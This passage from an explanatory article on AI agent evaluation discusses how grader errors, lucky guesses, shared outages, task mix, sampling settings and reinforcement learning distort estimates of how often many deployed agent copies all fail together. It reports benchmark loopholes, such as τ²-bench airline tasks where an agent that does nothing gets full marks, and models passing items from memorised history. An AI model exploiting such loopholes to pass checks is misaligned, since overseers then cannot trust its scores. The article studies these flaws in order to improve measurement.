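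The test system can also make a task look impossible for only some agents. Anthropic describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. If the memory limit is strict, the system stops these runs before the model writes any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

The effect of grading errors on joint failure depends on whether they repeat on the same items. Suppose an agent's true p is 0.9 on every item, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct runs. If these errors occur at random across runs, the measured p is 0.855 on every item, and the measured joint failure rate for 20 copies is still practically zero. If the grader instead rejects every run on 5% of the items, the measured joint failure rate is 5%. Measured pass@1 is 85.5% in both cases.

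In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures of agents that operate browsers and desktop computers. In 10.7% of them, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the run, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, so every run on it would fail. The wrongly rejected runs are harder to interpret because the review covered only single runs, so it is unclear whether the grader would also reject the next correct run.

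Results from other models can put an upper limit on the number of faulty items. Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 runs on 106 of Li and colleagues' office tasks, but Kimi-K3 did so on only 31, so Kimi-K3 passed at least 75 of the 106 at least once. At most 31 of the 106 are therefore impossible to pass, and without them Claude Opus 5's joint failure rate would be at least 14.8%, compared with the measured 20.9%. This check doesn't rule out a grader that accepts Kimi-K3's approach to a task but wrongly rejects Claude's. It is also of little use for GPT-5.4, which failed every run on 45 tasks, because as many as 31 of those could be faulty.

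### Successes that hide joint failure

Other errors, such as counting lucky guesses as successes, make joint failure look rarer than it is. Dragoi and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and the model's pass@k reached 1 by 8,192 tries. An agent that picked one of the 30 values at random would have p = 1/30 on every problem. Its pass@k would exceed 99.9% after about 200 runs, even though it could not solve any of the problems.

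Let g be the chance that a run passes an item the agent can't really solve. All k runs on such an item fail with probability (1 − g)^k, so the results show only this share of the true joint failures.

| Chance of an undeserved pass (g) | Share visible with 20 runs | Share visible with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 51% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 90% |

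To measure joint failure for k copies, an evaluator needs a grader whose rate of wrongly passing failed runs, g, is far below 1/k. A grader that wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred is accurate enough for pass@1, but it would miss nearly all the joint failures of 1,000 copies. Lucky guesses by deployed copies are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Some graders pass the same bad work every time. *Veritas* (2026) examines τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service benchmark τ-bench, and finds 23 airline tasks on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The correct action on these tasks is to leave the database unchanged, and the grader does not require any particular information in the replies. Every deployed copy could leave the customer without an answer, and the benchmark would still record p = 1.

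Models can also pass faulty items from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. The software's public history was probably in the model's training data. Deployed copies will not have seen the solution to a customer's new problem, so p on items passed from memory is too high to describe how they perform.

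### Faults that all copies share

Suppose an agent has p = 0.9 on every item, but 1% of the time a shared fault, such as a database outage, makes every copy fail. An evaluator who tests the agent when there is no fault would predict that 20 copies all fail with probability 0.1^20, or 10^(−20). The true probability is about 1%. The evaluator could hardly detect the error from pass@1, which is 90% without the fault and 89.1% overall.

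Spreading the test over many days does not correct the prediction. If the evaluator makes each of an item's 20 runs on a different day, and the fault occurs on 1% of days, each run fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9%. The runs are independent because they fall on different days, and the predicted joint failure rate is 0.109^20, which is still practically zero. But deployed copies often run at the same time, so the fault affects them together.

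Let q(x, t) be the failure probability on item x at time t. If k copies run at the same time, they all fail with probability E[q(x, t)^k]. A test that spreads its runs over time averages q over t before taking the power, which by Jensen's inequality gives an equal or lower rate. The evaluator should therefore run an item k times at once and repeat this on many occasions. An evaluator needs about 300 separate occasions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 1% of the time.

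Real faults are often only partly shared between copies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, rising to 16% in the worst hour. If each request had been misrouted independently, several copies would rarely have met the bug together. But the routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, and retrying in the same conversation was less likely to help. Another bug corrupted answers on one type of chip but did not occur on other companies' cloud platforms, so it would not have affected all the copies of an operator who used two platforms.

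These bugs made failure more likely but not certain, and Anthropic does not report how much more likely. Its own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Copies can also affect one another. Li and colleagues reset the database for every attempt, but deployed copies usually work on the same records. If five copies try to book a hotel's last room, one succeeds and four fail, even if each would have succeeded alone. Copies that hand work to each other can also pass on mistakes, as in the two-agent missions described earlier.

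### The mix of items

Suppose a population contains ordinary items with a success probability of, say, p = 0.9 and hard items with p = 0.001. The probability that many copies all fail comes almost entirely from the hard items, so it is roughly proportional to their share of the population. Pass@1 depends mostly on the ordinary items.

| Share of hard items | pass@1 | 20 copies all fail | 1,000 copies all fail |
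|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 88.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 86.4% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

Going from 2% to 4% lowers pass@1 by less than two points but doubles the joint failure rate.

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of item is in real use can correct for the difference by calculating the joint failure rate for each kind and averaging these rates, each weighted by its kind's share of real use. This requires enough items of every kind. Li and colleagues have about 100 tasks in each of their five business areas, so a joint failure rate of 10% in one area would come from joint failures on about ten tasks. Reweighting also cannot correct for real tasks being harder than benchmark tasks of the same kind.

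Benchmark authors do not choose tasks by how common they are. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues classified 555 rejected submissions to Terminal-Bench, and the most frequent reason for rejection was that the task was too easy. Rejecting easy tasks gives the benchmark a larger share of hard items than real use has, which makes its joint failure rate too high. But reviewers also rejected tasks with ambiguous instructions or unpredictable results. Real requests often have these flaws, and copies may well fail on them together, so excluding such tasks may push the rate down. The overall direction of the error is unclear.

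Small changes to an item can matter too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose tests that reword the instructions, rearrange the data that tools return, or inject faults such as timeouts. The score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. This ratio helps predict average performance but can miss joint failures. If an agent has p = 0.9 on every item and rewording makes 1% of the items impossible for it, the ratio is 0.99, while the share of items on which all 20 copies fail rises from practically zero to 1%. To detect this, evaluators would have to run each reworded item repeatedly and count the items on which every run fails.

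The joint failure rate applies only when copies receive the same item, and in most deployments they usually work on different ones. The items they share may not be typical. If requests arrive independently and an item makes up a fraction f of them, k copies all receive it with probability f^k. An item ten times as common as another is therefore 10^k times as likely to reach all k copies. Items that copies share by coincidence are mostly the most common requests, which developers have probably tested well.

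Sometimes, though, a single event sends the same item to many copies. For example, a faulty software update might cause the same unfamiliar error for thousands of customers on one morning. An evaluator who wants to predict the resulting joint failures needs a sample of such events, and a benchmark of everyday requests may contain none.

### Sampling, software and time limits

The distribution of an agent's per-item success probabilities changes with its settings. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software repair, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. If temperature zero removed all randomness, every copy would give the same result and extra copies would never help, but in practice some randomness remains, so they help a little. A company that lowers the temperature to make its agents more consistent may also make them fail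 on the same tasks more often.

The software around the model can matter even more. Another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.8% of the tasks with one set of agent software and 35.4% with another, both at temperature zero.

Part of such a gap can come from time limits. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with a simpler alternative, but allowing up to 32 times as much time closed most of the gap. More than half of the failed runs in their main tests had run out of time. If an agent always needs longer than the limit to complete a task, that task has p = 0 in the test, however many copies are run. Deployed copies with no deadline might complete it every time.

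### What reinforcement learning does to the distribution

A developer may also train a model further after testing it. In the usual form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries each training problem several times, and the update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Decugis and colleagues show that a common method, Dr. GRPO, weights each problem in proportion to p(1 − p). This weight is highest at p = 0.5, so the model improves fastest on problems of medium difficulty, and their p moves towards 1. The weight is zero at p = 1 and at p = 0, where the model has no successful attempts to reinforce.

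Training can also make a model worse at hard problems. All the problems share the same model parameters, and training maximises the average reward, so, as Wang and colleagues argue, an update can damage performance on a few problems if it helps on many others. Training can then raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k, as in the earlier example with two problems.

In 2025, Dragoi and colleagues found this pattern on probability problems that differed from those in training. The untrained Qwen model had a lower pass@1 than the trained versions but a much higher pass@k at large k. Its advantage came from problems it solved very rarely. Its Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success probability above τ, fell sharply when τ rose from 1% to 2.5%. Lucky guesses could explain part of such an advantage.

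In the same experiments, training also moved problems away from p = 0. The table gives averages over five kinds of mathematics problem, which again differ from those used in training.

| Model | pass@1 | Problems with p of at least 0.2 | Problems with p of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

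The share of problems with p of at least 0.2 grew, which could not happen if training only pushed problems from the middle towards the two ends. At least one of twenty copies almost always solves a problem with p = 0.2, so training nearly eliminated the chance that all twenty fail on these additional problems. Training does not always raise pass@1, and one of the five methods in the study lowered it from 49.7% to 44.0% on a set of integration problems.

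Wang and colleagues give a reason why training might make new problems solvable. If a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently, its chance of completing the task is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If training raised the success rate for each step to 70%, that chance would rise to 17%, and the chance that 20 copies all fail would drop from 95% to 2.5%. To test this, they trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. These tasks suit the argument because their steps are clear and separate, and it may not apply to problems where the difficulty lies in finding the right approach.

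Results from Decugis and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of this depends on the training method. They replaced the weight p(1 − p) with p(1 − p)^α, which is highest at p = 1/(1 + α), so a larger α shifts the emphasis to harder problems. Pass@100 was highest when the emphasis fell on problems with p between 0.25 and 0.4. A version that adjusted the weights during training beat the best fixed-weight methods at every k they measured. Because these results only compare training methods, they do not show whether the untrained model would overtake the trained ones at a larger k.

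A developer therefore can't tell from a rise in pass@1 whether joint failures have become rarer. After each round of training, the developer needs to rerun the items that the old version sometimes solved as well as those it always failed, because the new version may always fail on some of the former.
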